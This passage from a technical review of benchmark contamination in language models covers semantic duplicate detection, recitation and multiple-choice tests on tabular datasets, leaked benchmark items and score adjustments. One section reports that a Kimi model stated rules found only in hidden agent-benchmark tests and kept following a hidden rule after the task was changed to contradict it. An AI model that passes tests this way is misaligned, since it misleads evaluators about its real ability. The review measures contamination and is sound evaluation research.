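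No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. Most filters look for shared wording, but most of the duplicates share little wording with the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 pairs by type. The most common type, a different problem that the same algorithm solves, made up 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs. Near-verbatim restatements made up 15.3% and 2.2%, respectively.

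One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string. The matching training example is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same. But they have almost no words in common, so no n-gram filter could be expected to match them.

The comparison is slightly biased against the filters because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data. The easiest duplicates to catch may already have been gone, in which case the same filters would remove a larger share from raw web text. The comparison still shows that a developer who reports removing overlapping n-grams has ruled out very little semantic duplication. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the procedures for nine model releases, and only the one for Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned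 a semantic method, without giving details.

Embedding similarity alone would not filter duplicates well. Among the closest matches, the share of true duplicates was almost zero below a similarity of 0.35 and rose to between 60% and 85% above 0.8. A strict threshold would miss many duplicates, while a loose one would also remove a lot of harmless text. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that researchers release a small model trained to recognise duplicates. Their first such models agreed with the judge's labels on 95% to 97% of a held-out sample.

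It is also unclear how much of this material a filter should remove. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and the duplicate is a line of code containing the formula. Like the weekdays in T4, the formula would be in the training data even if MBPP had never existed. The search shows that the training data covers what MBPP tests, but not that the text came from the benchmark.

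### Degrees of overlap in code

A single "duplicate" label does not distinguish a reworded exercise from a different exercise that needs the same method. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) separates these cases with a system that compares each benchmark task with the tasks in a fine-tuning dataset and gives each pair one of four labels. The table shows an example of each label and how often it occurred among 540 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand.

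| Label | Benchmark task | Training task | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array | 5.4% |
| Nearly identical | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position | 20.0% |
| Shared logic | Return the longest string, settling ties alphabetically | Print the longest string | 23.7% |
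| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path through a network | 50.9% |

Di and colleagues chose the pairs from those with an embedding similarity above 0.5, so these shares are not rates of contamination in the training data. Half of the pairs were still unrelated, which again shows that embedding similarity establishes little without a judge.

The system first rewrites all tasks in a uniform style. It then discards pairs with a similarity of 0.6 or less, labels those at 0.9 or more as functionally identical, and passes the rest to a language model. Finally, it drops any pair that involves a trivial task.

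With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, the system reached an F1 score of 0.91 on the four labels. F1 combines the share of a system's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is a perfect score. When Di and colleagues reduced the labels to contaminated or not, the system scored 0.92. A search based on wording scored 0.57, one that also compared the programs scored 0.65, and a similarity threshold alone scored 0.58. An earlier method that also used GPT-5 as a judge scored 0.29 because it found only 17% of the contaminated cases, although everything it flagged was contaminated.

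The boundaries between the labels remain uncertain. More than a third of the errors that Di and colleagues examined were confusions between neighbouring categories. Their examples show why. Asking for the position of the largest number seems at least as big a change as adding a rule for ties, yet they call the first pair "nearly identical" and say the second only has "shared logic".

The most common type of duplicate in the Olmo 3 search was a different problem that uses the same algorithm. This roughly corresponds to "shared logic", the weakest of the three degrees of overlap. If Spiesberger and colleagues had counted only the two stronger degrees, their figures would probably have been lower, especially for CodeForces.

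The filter for trivial tasks removed 18.61% of the pairs that the system had flagged. Di and colleagues reason that basic operations appear in countless tutorials and textbooks, so finding one in both the benchmark and the training data does not suggest a leak. Their instructions to the model list finding the largest number in an array as a trivial operation, so the final count would probably exclude their own example of functionally identical tasks. But the filter is based only on how simple a task is, not on where the training text came from, so a well-known but more complicated algorithm would still count as contamination.

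### The missing search for descriptions

All these searches look for test items, or for problems and facts that would answer them. None counts tutorials, papers or documentation that describe a dataset as a whole, and no other published search appears to either. It is therefore unknown how often descriptions of the Adult dataset appear in training data, compared with copies of its records.

Two papers discuss training text that is related to a benchmark, but neither measures how much of it there is. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French and English models, discusses "indirect leakage" from a benchmark's sources. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, draws partly on the instruction site WikiHow, and the paper suggests that many WikiHow pages may be in the training data of models that developers test on it. It does not count those pages, and its search for another benchmark, MMLU, looks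 for exact questions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that benchmark questions leak into forums, blog posts and teaching material, and that n-gram checks cannot capture how related text bears on a test. It proposes a test of the model's behaviour rather than a search for such text.

The existing methods would be difficult to adapt because they compare one training text with one test item. A tutorial on who tends to earn more than $50,000 in the Adult dataset, for example, is not very similar to any single record. Even if an embedding search retrieved it, a judge that checked whether the two texts posed the same problem would reject it. *IronLLM*'s rule would exclude it for the same reason.

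A rough count should still be possible for Adult. The feature name "fnlwgt" is unusual enough to identify most pages that discuss the dataset's columns, and anyone can search the index that Xu, Liu and colleagues built through a web page. A judge could sort the results into copied records, documentation, summary statistics and findings. Many pages would fit more than one group, as the published solution to the Pandas exercise does. The count would also miss articles that report a finding without naming any columns. But it would show whether descriptions of the dataset are common or rare in the text that models learn from, which nobody has yet measured.

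## Tests that ask the model to reproduce records

When the training data is not public, outsiders have to judge from a model's output whether it has seen a dataset. Bordt and colleagues designed four tests for tabular datasets. Each test gives the model part of a dataset's CSV file and asks it to supply a missing part word for word.

### The four tests

| Test | What the model receives | What it must write |
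|---|---|---|
| Header | The opening rows of the file, cut off partway through a row | The rest of that row and the rows that follow |
| Row completion | A run of consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The next row |
| Feature completion | A random row without one value that is almost unique to it | The missing value |
| First token | The same rows as in row completion | The start of the next row |

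For the header test, Bordt and colleagues cut the file off in its second, fourth, sixth or eighth row and keep the model's best continuation. The model passes if it completes at least the next row. One prompt for the Adult dataset stops in the middle of a job title in the third record, at "Handlers-cleane", and the model's answer begins with "rs". In another run, GPT-4 wrote the next seven rows without a mistake, including each person's census weight.

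In row completion, the model continues the file from a random place. One prompt for Titanic lists 15 consecutive passengers, and the model has to supply the 16th with the right name, age, ticket number and fare. In feature completion, the model must fill in a value that the rest of the row does not determine, such as fnlwgt in Adult. This test could not be run on Iris, a table of flower measurements, because it has no such column.

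The first-token test checks only the first token (the piece of text a model writes in one step), which in Adult is the beginning of the next person's age. Because Adult's rows are in random order, a model that has not stored the file can do no better than always giving the most common first token.

Bordt and colleagues start each prompt with solved examples to show a chat model what to do. The examples for the header test come from other datasets, so they reveal nothing about the dataset being tested. The published prompts for row and feature completion use other rows of the same dataset as examples.

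### What success and failure prove

The tests work because some values in a table are effectively random. The training part of Adult contains about 21,600 different census weights. Even a model that knew all of them and guessed at random would give the right weight for a person only about once in 21,600 attempts. Its chance of getting two right in 250 attempts would be below one in 10,000, so even a few correct answers would be almost conclusive evidence that the records were in the model's training data.

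The same number of correct answers is weaker evidence of memorization when a table has little variety. Many of the 150 rows in Iris are nearly identical, so a model can guess some of them correctly. Bordt and colleagues therefore judged the results by hand, weighing the number of correct answers against the randomness of the data.

For the same reason, a near match can wrongly suggest memorisation. In their earlier paper, Bordt and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 for random records from Adult. On average, the generated records shared 13.3 of their 15 values with the closest real record, only slightly more than the 12.7 that a typical real record shares with the closest other record in the dataset. None of the generated records was an exact copy.

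A failure to reproduce records is much harder to interpret. Bordt and colleagues describe the tests as highly significant but of unknown power, meaning that false alarms are rare but nobody knows how often the tests miss a dataset that the model has stored. Any claim of semantic contamination that rests on such a failure is therefore uncertain.

These tests can miss contamination. In an ordinary chat, for example, GPT-4 responded that it did not know the column names of the FICO dataset because it had never seen the dataset in training. After Bordt and colleagues showed it the column names of other datasets, it listed FICO's correctly. Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025) point out in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* that some models may also have filters that limit what they recite.

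### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recited

The original results are for two OpenAI models that are long out of date, but they are still the clearest example of how much recall can differ between datasets. The table shows how many rows or values each model completed correctly.

| Dataset | Opening rows | Random rows, GPT-3.5 | Random rows, GPT-4 | Unique values, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Recited | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
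| Iris | Recited | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | Not tested |
| Diabetes | Recited | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | Recited | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | Recited | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO | Not recited | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | Not recited | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |

GPT-4 had evidently memorized most of the Titanic and Iris datasets. It could write out the whole Iris file when prompted with only the first few rows. GPT-3.5 had also memorized most of Titanic, but its result for Iris is ambiguous because so many of the flowers are alike.

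For the Titanic dataset, row completion is better evidence than feature completion that the model was trained on the file itself. A model could conceivably have learned a passenger's name and ticket number from a history of the sinking. But a history would not show which passenger comes next in the file, because the rows are not in alphabetical order or any other obvious sequence.

GPT-4 recalled only the opening rows of Adult. On the first-token test, it was right 27% of the time, and always giving the most common first token would have been right 26% of the time. Some of its wrong answers for the census weight appear to come from the rows it had memorized. In the 25 attempts that Bordt and colleagues print, 234721 and 209642 each occur twice, and these are the weights of the fourth and eighth people in the file.

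Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five open models with between 7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Most could reproduce the opening rows of popular datasets, but they usually failed to reproduce random rows from datasets other than Iris. Google's Gemma 2 27B also reproduced random rows from Titanic.

### FICO

The credit-scoring company FICO released a table of borrowers for a competition to predict whether each was a good or bad risk. Anyone who signs a data usage agreement can obtain the table, but its creators never put the file on the open web. Papers and tutorials about it are freely available, so the table is a natural test of what a model learns about a dataset when the records are hard to find.

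GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both listed the column names, including some that are hard to guess, such as "MSinceOldestTradeOpen", and could supply values in the right format. But neither could continue the opening rows.

The few correct answers on random rows are not evidence of recall. In the run that Bordt and colleagues print, GPT-4 completed only one row correctly. Every value in that row is −9, and the file contains many copies of it. The same rows could explain its 14 correct answers out of 250 (5.6%) on feature completion, since duplicates make up about 5.6% of the file. A model can easily guess the missing value in a row of −9s.

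This looks like semantic contamination, since both models had information about the dataset but showed no recall of its records. However, a model could also name FICO's columns and their possible values if it had trained on a copy of a documentation page that lists them, and that would be syntactic contamination under the definition in the first version of Silvestri and colleagues' paper. Someone other than FICO may also have posted the file, and the model may have trained on it without storing it.

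Kaggle released Spaceship Titanic, an invented dataset, in 2022. A later version of GPT-4, with training data up to December 2023, could name the dataset's columns and their values but recited no rows. The file was freely available, so the rows may have been in the training data even though the model did not recite them.

The models' knowledge of FICO was also fairly shallow. When Bordt and colleagues asked for random records, the relations between columns matched the real data for Titanic and California Housing, but not for FICO. A model that knows only that a column is called "MSinceOldestTradeOpen" has not learned which borrowers repay their debts. FICO shows that a model can learn a dataset's vocabulary without its records, but not that it can learn the dataset's patterns from descriptions.

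### Deciding how much recall is enough

Silvestri and colleagues later repeated the four tests on six open models, most of them smaller than those in the original study. The table shows how many of 250 random rows each model completed.

| Model | Adult | Iris | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 52 | 10 |
| Qwen-7B | 0 | 109 | 0 |
| Llama-8B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen-14B | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen-32B | 0 | 182 | 12 |
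| GPT-OSS | 0 | 48 | 0 |

They conclude that the tests miss contamination with Adult and Titanic that their own multiple-choice questions detected. They also object that the tests provide no criterion for when recall amounts to contamination. On Iris, for example, 182 correct rows clearly indicate memorisation, but it is unclear whether 5 would.

The objection is fair, but the Titanic results are stronger evidence than Silvestri and colleagues suggest. A Titanic row contains a name, a ticket number and a fare, so no model could guess 10 rows correctly. By the reasoning of Bordt and colleagues, 10 rows of Titanic are much better evidence of exposure than 5 or even 50 rows of Iris. A useful criterion would have to compare each count with the number of rows a model could get right by guessing.

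The first-token results from this repeat are probably unreliable. Every model scored 0 out of 250 on every dataset, but Qwen-32B completed 182 Iris rows. A correct row must start with a correct token, so Qwen-32B should have scored at least about as well on the first-token test for Iris. The zeros more likely reflect a problem with how the test was run or scored.

Ronval and colleagues had already proposed an automatic rule and applied it to 15 models. The rule looks up each word of the expected answer in an English dictionary. If any words are not in the dictionary, the model's output needs to contain only one of them to count as a hint of contamination. If all the words are in the dictionary, the output must contain all of them. When the model has to complete a record, every missing value must match exactly. A single hint is enough for the model to fail the test.

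In a list of Adult's columns, the word "fnlwgt" alone would therefore be enough. It is a reasonable sign of exposure because a model is unlikely to produce it by accident. None of the models showed signs of exposure to a thyroid cancer dataset released after their training cutoffs, which suggests that false alarms are rare for such questions.

The rule is less convincing for records. One of the tests removes the last three values from a row. In the original Adult file, these are working hours, country and income. Four of the first eight people work 40 hours, come from the United States and earn no more than $50,000, so a model that always gave this answer would soon be right at least once.

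The rule also gives little evidence of the kind of exposure, because a tutorial, a documentation page and the file itself all contain the word "fnlwgt". Ronval and colleagues treat naming a column's possible values as a test of memorisation rather than knowledge about the dataset, but a model could learn the values of "occupation" from Adult's documentation without training on any of its records.

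### Test sets recited in order

Recent models can recite far more than these results suggest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) tested four base models on 20 text and code benchmarks. A base model has been through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but not the post-training that turns it into an assistant.

Qin and colleagues gave the model a few solved examples followed by a test question, as in an ordinary test. Normally the model stops after its answer, but they removed the stopping signals so that it kept writing until it reached a length limit. They then compared the extra text with the test set, excluding the current question and the solved examples, so the model could not produce a match by copying from the prompt.

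An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question together with any answer options or accompanying passage and the correct answer. Differences in capitalization and spacing do not matter, but a paraphrase does not count. For programming exercises, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not a different program that works equally well.

Under this rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It also reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of HumanEval. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced only 9.1% of HumanEval and no complete items from OpenBookQA.

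ERNIE also recited many items in the order of the test set, which is clear syntactic contamination. After solving one HumanEval exercise, it wrote out the next four with their solutions, including the misspelling "examble" in one of them. A long run in the right order suggests that the model trained on a copy of the benchmark file, whereas web pages that quote individual exercises could explain isolated matches.

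A match is not always evidence of a leak. The four models each reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a test of common sense built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model given one sentence of a pair can often write the other, so Qin and colleagues do not treat these matches as evidence of contamination.

A lack of matches does not show that the training data was clean. Results on HumanEval+ show how much the strict rule can miss. HumanEval+ uses the same exercises as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the exercises but the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1%, presumably because it had memorized the solutions from the original HumanEval.

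### Scores without the leaked items

Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's score, giving no credit for any item that the model had reproduced. If a benchmark has *N* items, *s*ᵢ is the credit for item *i*, and *L* is the set of leaked items, the adjusted score is

*A* = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ, summed over the items not in *L*.

The total number of items stays the same, so a leaked item counts as a wrong answer. The table shows averages over the 20 benchmarks for the strict rule and for a looser one that only requires reproducing the question.

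| Base model | Original score | Adjusted, strict rule | Adjusted, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its adjusted score of 68.55 is not its real level of ability, because the adjustment assumes that the model would have failed every leaked item if it had not seen it. If the search had found every leak, the adjusted score would be a lower bound on what the model would have scored without seeing the leaked items.

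ERNIE's score on HumanEval drops from 100% to 3.66% when the exercises it reproduced no longer earn credit. It had reproduced 158 of the 164 exercises, and it solved all six of the others. Six exercises are too few to show how good it is at programming, but they give no reason to think that it is bad.

The lower bound also depends on finding every leak, because correct answers to undetected leaked questions still count towards the score. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval+ is 78.66%, although the model had recited the text of nearly all the exercises. In the other direction, the adjustment deducts points for WinoGrande matches, which account for about a third of the 1.5 points that DeepSeek's model lost.

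Comparing leaked items with the rest is more informative when there are enough of both. ERNIE reproduced 155 of the 448 items in the science benchmark GPQA, with the correct answers. The published scores imply that in the ordinary test it answered 76% of those items correctly, compared with 50% of the others. The leak may explain the gap, but the reproduced questions could also have been easier.

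The same figures show that the model got 37 questions wrong even though it could recite the answers in another context. This supports Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorisation and exploitation.

### Rules missing from the instructions

A model can also reveal knowledge of a test without reciting it. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and hidden tests check the results. According to Qin and colleagues, Schaeffer and Räuker reported in November 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated rules found only in the hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, treating them as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so.

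Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment with one attempt per task and used another language model to look for such rules. They found at least one possible case in 9 of 63 tasks for K3.1 Pro and in 1 of 63 for K3. When they wrote the start of each model's reasoning to get it to list its instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

In one task, the agent must harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed the four ranges that the hidden test checks. This is limited evidence of contamination, because ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass are standard material in music textbooks, and a model with good musical knowledge might choose the same ones.

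World knowledge is a less likely explanation for another result from Schaeffer and Räuker. When they edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, K3.1 Pro continued to follow the old rule. A model that was only filling a gap in its instructions with a sensible guess should have changed its behaviour once the instructions were explicit. (K3.1 Pro also scored lower on altered coding tasks in a separate benchmark, MaxxBench.)

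The exposure probably happened during post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, so the two models share their pretraining. If the rules had come from pretraining alone, K3 should have stated them about as often.

It is less clear whether the model trained on a copy of the tests. It could instead have learned the rules from worked solutions or from a description of what the tests check. It could also have learned them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. If the hidden tests decided the reward, the model could have learned to follow their rules without ever processing their text.

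In the published examples, K3.1 Pro describes what a rule requires but does not reproduce the code that enforces it. This suggests that the model was exposed to the content of particular test items, which a paraphrase could have provided, but does not establish verbatim contamination. Test code reproduced with an arbitrary variable name or a spelling mistake intact would be much stronger evidence that the training data contained a verbatim copy.

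## Multiple-choice tests on original and altered tables

A model may recognise a record among several options even if it cannot write it out. Multiple-choice tests measure this weaker kind of memory. They can detect exposure that recitation tests miss, but they also give a model more ways to find the right answer without having seen the data.

### Quizzes on text

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) introduced such a test for text benchmarks. Each question has five options: a benchmark item in its original wording, three versions in which GPT-4 replaced some words with synonyms, and "none of the provided options". The four wordings mean nearly the same thing, so a model that keeps choosing the original presumably remembers it.

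Models also choose some answer positions more often than others. Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 100 questions based on AG News, a collection of news articles, in which every version was rewritten. It chose option A 29 times, "none" 71 times, and never B, C or D. When they put the original items in position B, it chose B 88 times. They place the originals only in positions that a model rarely chooses, so that a tendency to choose A is not mistaken for memorization.

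To check the quiz, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two datasets too recent for the models to have seen. The quiz estimated contamination at 70% to 87% when all its items came from these training items, 47% to 49% when half did, and 2% to 5% when none did. Asking the models to complete the same items word for word detected at most 1%. The quiz can therefore detect verbatim contamination that a recitation test misses. Golchin and Surdeanu did not train the models on paraphrases or descriptions, so it is unclear how well the quiz would detect semantic contamination.

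Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024) note in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* that the versions rewritten with synonyms often read less naturally, so a model may choose the original because it is better English. They gave the quiz to Claude 3 Sonnet, which picked the original for 91% of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But when they asked it to complete ten of the questions, none of its answers came close to the original text. Either the quiz is much more sensitive than the completion test, or it partly measures something else.

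Altered tables have a similar problem. A model can identify a record with a few random values as implausible even if the real record was not in its training data.

### The two tasks for tables

In Silvestri and colleagues' completion task, the model chooses the hidden values of a record, and in their existence task, it picks the genuine record from five. According to the revised version of their paper (2026), they hide or alter about a fifth of the columns (three of the 14 in Adult), and each option gives values for all of these columns. They never hide the target, which is the column the model has to predict in the benchmark itself. The model reasons in writing before it answers.

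The published completion question for Adult describes a married man from India who has a professional school degree, works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000. It leaves out his age, occupation and capital loss.

| Option | Occupation | Capital loss | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adm-clerical | 1669 | 82 |
| 2 | Farming-fishing | 2282 | 84 |
| 3 | Prof-specialty | 2415 | 39 |
| 4 | Farming-fishing | 1421 | 37 |
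| 5 | Farming-fishing | 1411 | 62 |

The answer is option 3. A reader who has never heard of the Adult dataset would probably choose it too, because a professional occupation fits the degree and few 82-year-olds work 67 hours a week.

A model can also answer the published existence question without remembering the record. The question shows five versions of a record about an 81-year-old widow from Hungary, which differ in type of employer, census weight and education number. All five give her a bachelor's degree, but only one has the education number 13, which is Adult's number for that degree. The others have 8, 8, 15 and 16. A model that has learned the numbering from a tutorial could use it to pick out the genuine record.

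### The altered copies

Silvestri and colleagues repeat the questions on altered copies of each table to find out what a model relies on. The revised version uses three such copies.

| Copy | What changes | What remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled ("like") | Every value is a new random draw from its own column | How often each value occurs | The links between columns, and the real records |
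| Coded ("obfuscated") | Columns become f1, f2 and so on, categories become codes such as c0 and c1, and the prompt no longer names the dataset | The numbers and the links between columns | The meaning of names and categories |
| Swapped | Each category takes the place of another throughout the column, and each numerical scale runs backwards | The links between columns, in disguise | The correct meaning of the values |

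In the resampled copy, the values in a row come from different people, so "Never-married" and "Husband" can appear in the same row. In the swapped copy, a number *x* becomes the column's minimum plus its maximum minus *x*. Ages in Adult run from 17 to 90, so the 39-year-old clerk in the first record becomes 68. His occupation and every other clerk's might all become "Craft-repair".

The coded copy leaves the numbers unchanged, so a model that had memorised the clerk's record could still connect the census weight 77516 with the age 39. In a table made up almost entirely of numbers, coding changes little except the column names. The coded copy also omits the dataset's name, so a drop in score may be due as much to the missing name as to the missing meanings.

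### The first version's conclusion

The first version of the paper (October 2025) used the resampled and coded copies. The table shows how often Qwen-32B chose the right option in the completion task. The Credit dataset covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and its target is whether each customer defaulted.

| Dataset | Original | Resampled | Coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 73% | 57% | 13% |
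| Credit | 78% | 38% | 69% |

Silvestri and colleagues concluded that models remember the meaning of a dataset and not the data itself. The results on the Adult dataset seem to support this. Qwen-32B did well when the words made sense and badly when they were replaced with codes, and in the existence task the models mostly failed to pick out real records. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* repeats the finding that contamination effects appear in datasets with strong semantic cues, such as meaningful column names.

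One passage in the first version describes the resampled copy as if it were the coded one. The difference matters to the argument because a lower score on the resampled copy suggests that the model was using the links between columns, while a lower score on the coded copy suggests that it was using names and categories.

### Guessing by frequency

A model can do much better than the 20% expected from random guessing if it knows which values are common.

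About 90% of the people in Adult come from the United States. If a question hides the country and all the wrong options have to differ from the true one, "United-States" appears exactly once for these people, as the correct answer. A model that always chose it would score about 90% without knowing anything about any individual. The first version does not state that the wrong options had to differ from the true one, but the revised version confirms that they do.

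The 57% score on the resampled copy of Adult is hard to explain unless the model used the frequency of each value. Every value in a resampled row is drawn independently, so the rest of the row gives no information about the hidden one. Knowing the frequencies probably also explains some of the 73% score on the original table. A model could have learned them from Adult's records or from an article about the dataset, but in many cases general knowledge would be enough, such as the fact that most people in an American survey are from the United States.

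The way Silvestri and colleagues chose the wrong options seems to make such guessing easier. In the published completion question, all five options include a capital loss, although about 95% of the people in Adult have none. If they had drawn the wrong options in proportion to how often each value occurs, most would have shown a capital loss of zero. They apparently draw from the list of distinct values, so a rare value is as likely to be chosen as a common one. A common true value therefore stands out.

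The revised version reduces this problem by choosing records with unusual combinations of values. Guessing common values then works less well on the original table, but probably not on the resampled copy, where the same row numbers contain new random draws, most of which are common values. The two sets of questions therefore differ in difficulty, so the gap between the scores does not measure how much the links between columns contributed.

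Another result suggests guessing by frequency. Qwen-32B's score on the completion task for Adult rose from 71% to 79% when Silvestri and colleagues hid half of the columns instead of a fifth, although they had expected the task to become harder because less of the record was visible. The score also rose on the resampled copy, from 55% to 65%. A model that compares frequencies would benefit from the change because each additional hidden column gives another clue to which option has the common values.

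### The coded copy of Credit

Qwen-32B lost nine percentage points on the coded copy of Credit and 40 on the resampled one, so the links between columns evidently mattered far more than the names for this dataset. Coding lowered the model's score less on Credit than on Adult, which would not be expected if models remembered only the meaning of a dataset.

Credit includes six monthly bills for each customer, and one month's bill often resembles the next. A model given the bills for June and August can choose a plausible amount for July without having trained on Credit or anything written about it, whether the column is called "BILL_AMT3" or "f14". Coding preserves the similarity between bills, but resampling destroys it.

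The revised version has results for more models. The table shows completion scores from a run in which the models' answers varied slightly at random.

| Model | Credit, original | Credit, coded | Diabetes, original | Diabetes, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 35% | 19% | 22% |
| Qwen-7B | 53% | 66% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-8B | 38% | 50% | 26% | 39% |
| Qwen-14B | 66% | 56% | 19% | 27% |
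| Qwen-32B | 76% | 57% | 23% | 21% |

The three smallest models did better on both tables without the names. Neither semantic contamination nor memorised records would predict this. Similar columns can explain how a model answers the coded questions, but not why it would answer them better than the originals. Perhaps small models compare the numbers more carefully when they have no names to reason about, though this is only a guess. The results do show that coding a table does more than remove its meaning.

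Qwen-32B scored 13% on the coded copy of Adult, which is worse than random guessing, so the codes must have pushed it towards wrong options. The drop in its score therefore overstates how much the model had relied on meaning.

Iris provides the clearest evidence against the first version's conclusion. Qwen-32B had completed 182 of 250 Iris rows in the recitation tests, so it had stored some of the records. In the run shown above, it scored 56% on the original Iris table but 12% on the coded copy, although coding doesn't change any of the measurements. A low score on a coded copy therefore does not show that a model knows only what the data means. A model that has memorised records can also fail once the names are gone, perhaps because it needs the dataset's name to retrieve them.

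### Picking out real records

The first version also argued from the models' inability to tell real records from altered ones, which is weak evidence that they had never seen the real ones. In Golchin and Surdeanu's experiment, models failed to recognise between 13% and 30% of the items they had certainly trained on. Samuel and colleagues trained Llama 2 on benchmark questions with answers rewritten to spell out the reasoning, and none of the five detection methods they tried, including two quizzes, reliably detected the contamination.

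In the revised version, larger models sometimes pick out the real record. On Titanic, only the larger models scored significantly above random guessing. The table shows the results of both tasks for Adult.

| Model | Completion, original | Completion, resampled | Existence, original | Existence, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 32% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen-7B | 48% | 41% | 30% | 46% |
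| Llama-8B | 48% | 39% | 25% | 32% |
| Qwen-14B | 65% | 55% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen-32B | 71% | 55% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama-70B | 72% | 57% | 52% | 49% |

In the existence task, the models identified the "genuine" rows of the resampled copy (last column) about as often as the real ones, and Qwen-7B did so much more often. Those "genuine" rows are random combinations that Silvestri and colleagues generated for the experiment, so no model can have seen them in training. Llama-70B's 52% therefore does not show that it recognized the real rows. The models must have used some other clue, most likely that the altered rows contained rarer values.

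On the swapped copy of Adult, the models chose the correct row only 9% to 15% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. On the swapped copy of Titanic, with half the columns altered, Qwen-32B was right 4% of the time. A model can score this low only by consistently favouring the wrong options. Swapping gives the correct row strange values (for example, a capital loss of zero becomes the largest in the table), while the random replacements often look more normal. A model that chooses whatever looks most plausible would therefore tend to choose wrongly.

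Iris is a more convincing case of recognition. With half the columns altered, Qwen-32B picked the real flower 51% of the time and the resampled one 17% of the time. Value frequencies cannot explain the gap, because they are the same in both tables. Rough knowledge of the relationships between a species' measurements would help with the original, but Qwen-32B also reproduced rows of the dataset, so it probably recognised some of the flowers too.

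Ronval and colleagues tried a simpler version of the existence task. They replaced one value in half of the records with a value from another row, then showed a model one record at a time and asked whether it was original. Guessing would score 50%. Most of the small open models were close to that, while GPT-4o scored 60% and Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 70%. These are averages over nine datasets, including the thyroid cancer table released after the models' training cutoffs. A separate score for that table would have shown how often a model can spot an altered record without prior exposure. Without it, the 70% could reflect either memory or an ability to judge which values belong together.

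An alternative test uses no altered records. Samuel and colleagues showed models an item from a benchmark and asked which of four others came next in the file. All four options are real, so none should look wrong. Most scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The main exception was IMDB, a set of film reviews, where Llama 3 reached 86% on the test split, possibly because neighbouring reviews often discuss the same film. Adult's rows have no such connection, so consistent success there would be strong evidence that the model had stored a copy, as it is in row completion. However, a model that had stored the records but not their order would fail.

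### Baselines and McNemar's test

The revised version deals with part of the frequency problem by comparing each model with three simple rules. One guesses at random. Another always picks the option with the most common values. The last also favours common values but leaves some room for chance, so an option twice as common as another is twice as likely to be its choice. For an option *o*, the score behind both frequency rules is

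*S*(*o*) = Σ log *p*(*v* | *c*),

where *p*(*v* | *c*) is the share of records that have the value *v* in column *c*, with a small correction for rare values, and the sum covers the hidden or altered columns. Numerical values count as equal if they fall in the same range. Each column is treated separately, so the rules know how many people are husbands but not that husbands are men.

To decide whether a model is better than a rule, Silvestri and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. They ask 200 questions per task for each copy of a table. Suppose that a model answers 96 of them correctly and a run of random guesses gets 40 right, with 19 questions that both get right. The model alone is then right on *b* = 77 questions, and the guesses alone are right on *c* = 21. McNemar's test ignores all the other questions, because they do not favour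 either side. If the model were no better than guessing, each of the *n* = *b* + *c* = 98 remaining questions would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. In its exact form, the test gives the probability of a result at least this good as

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) / 2ⁿ, summed from *k* = *b* to *n*,

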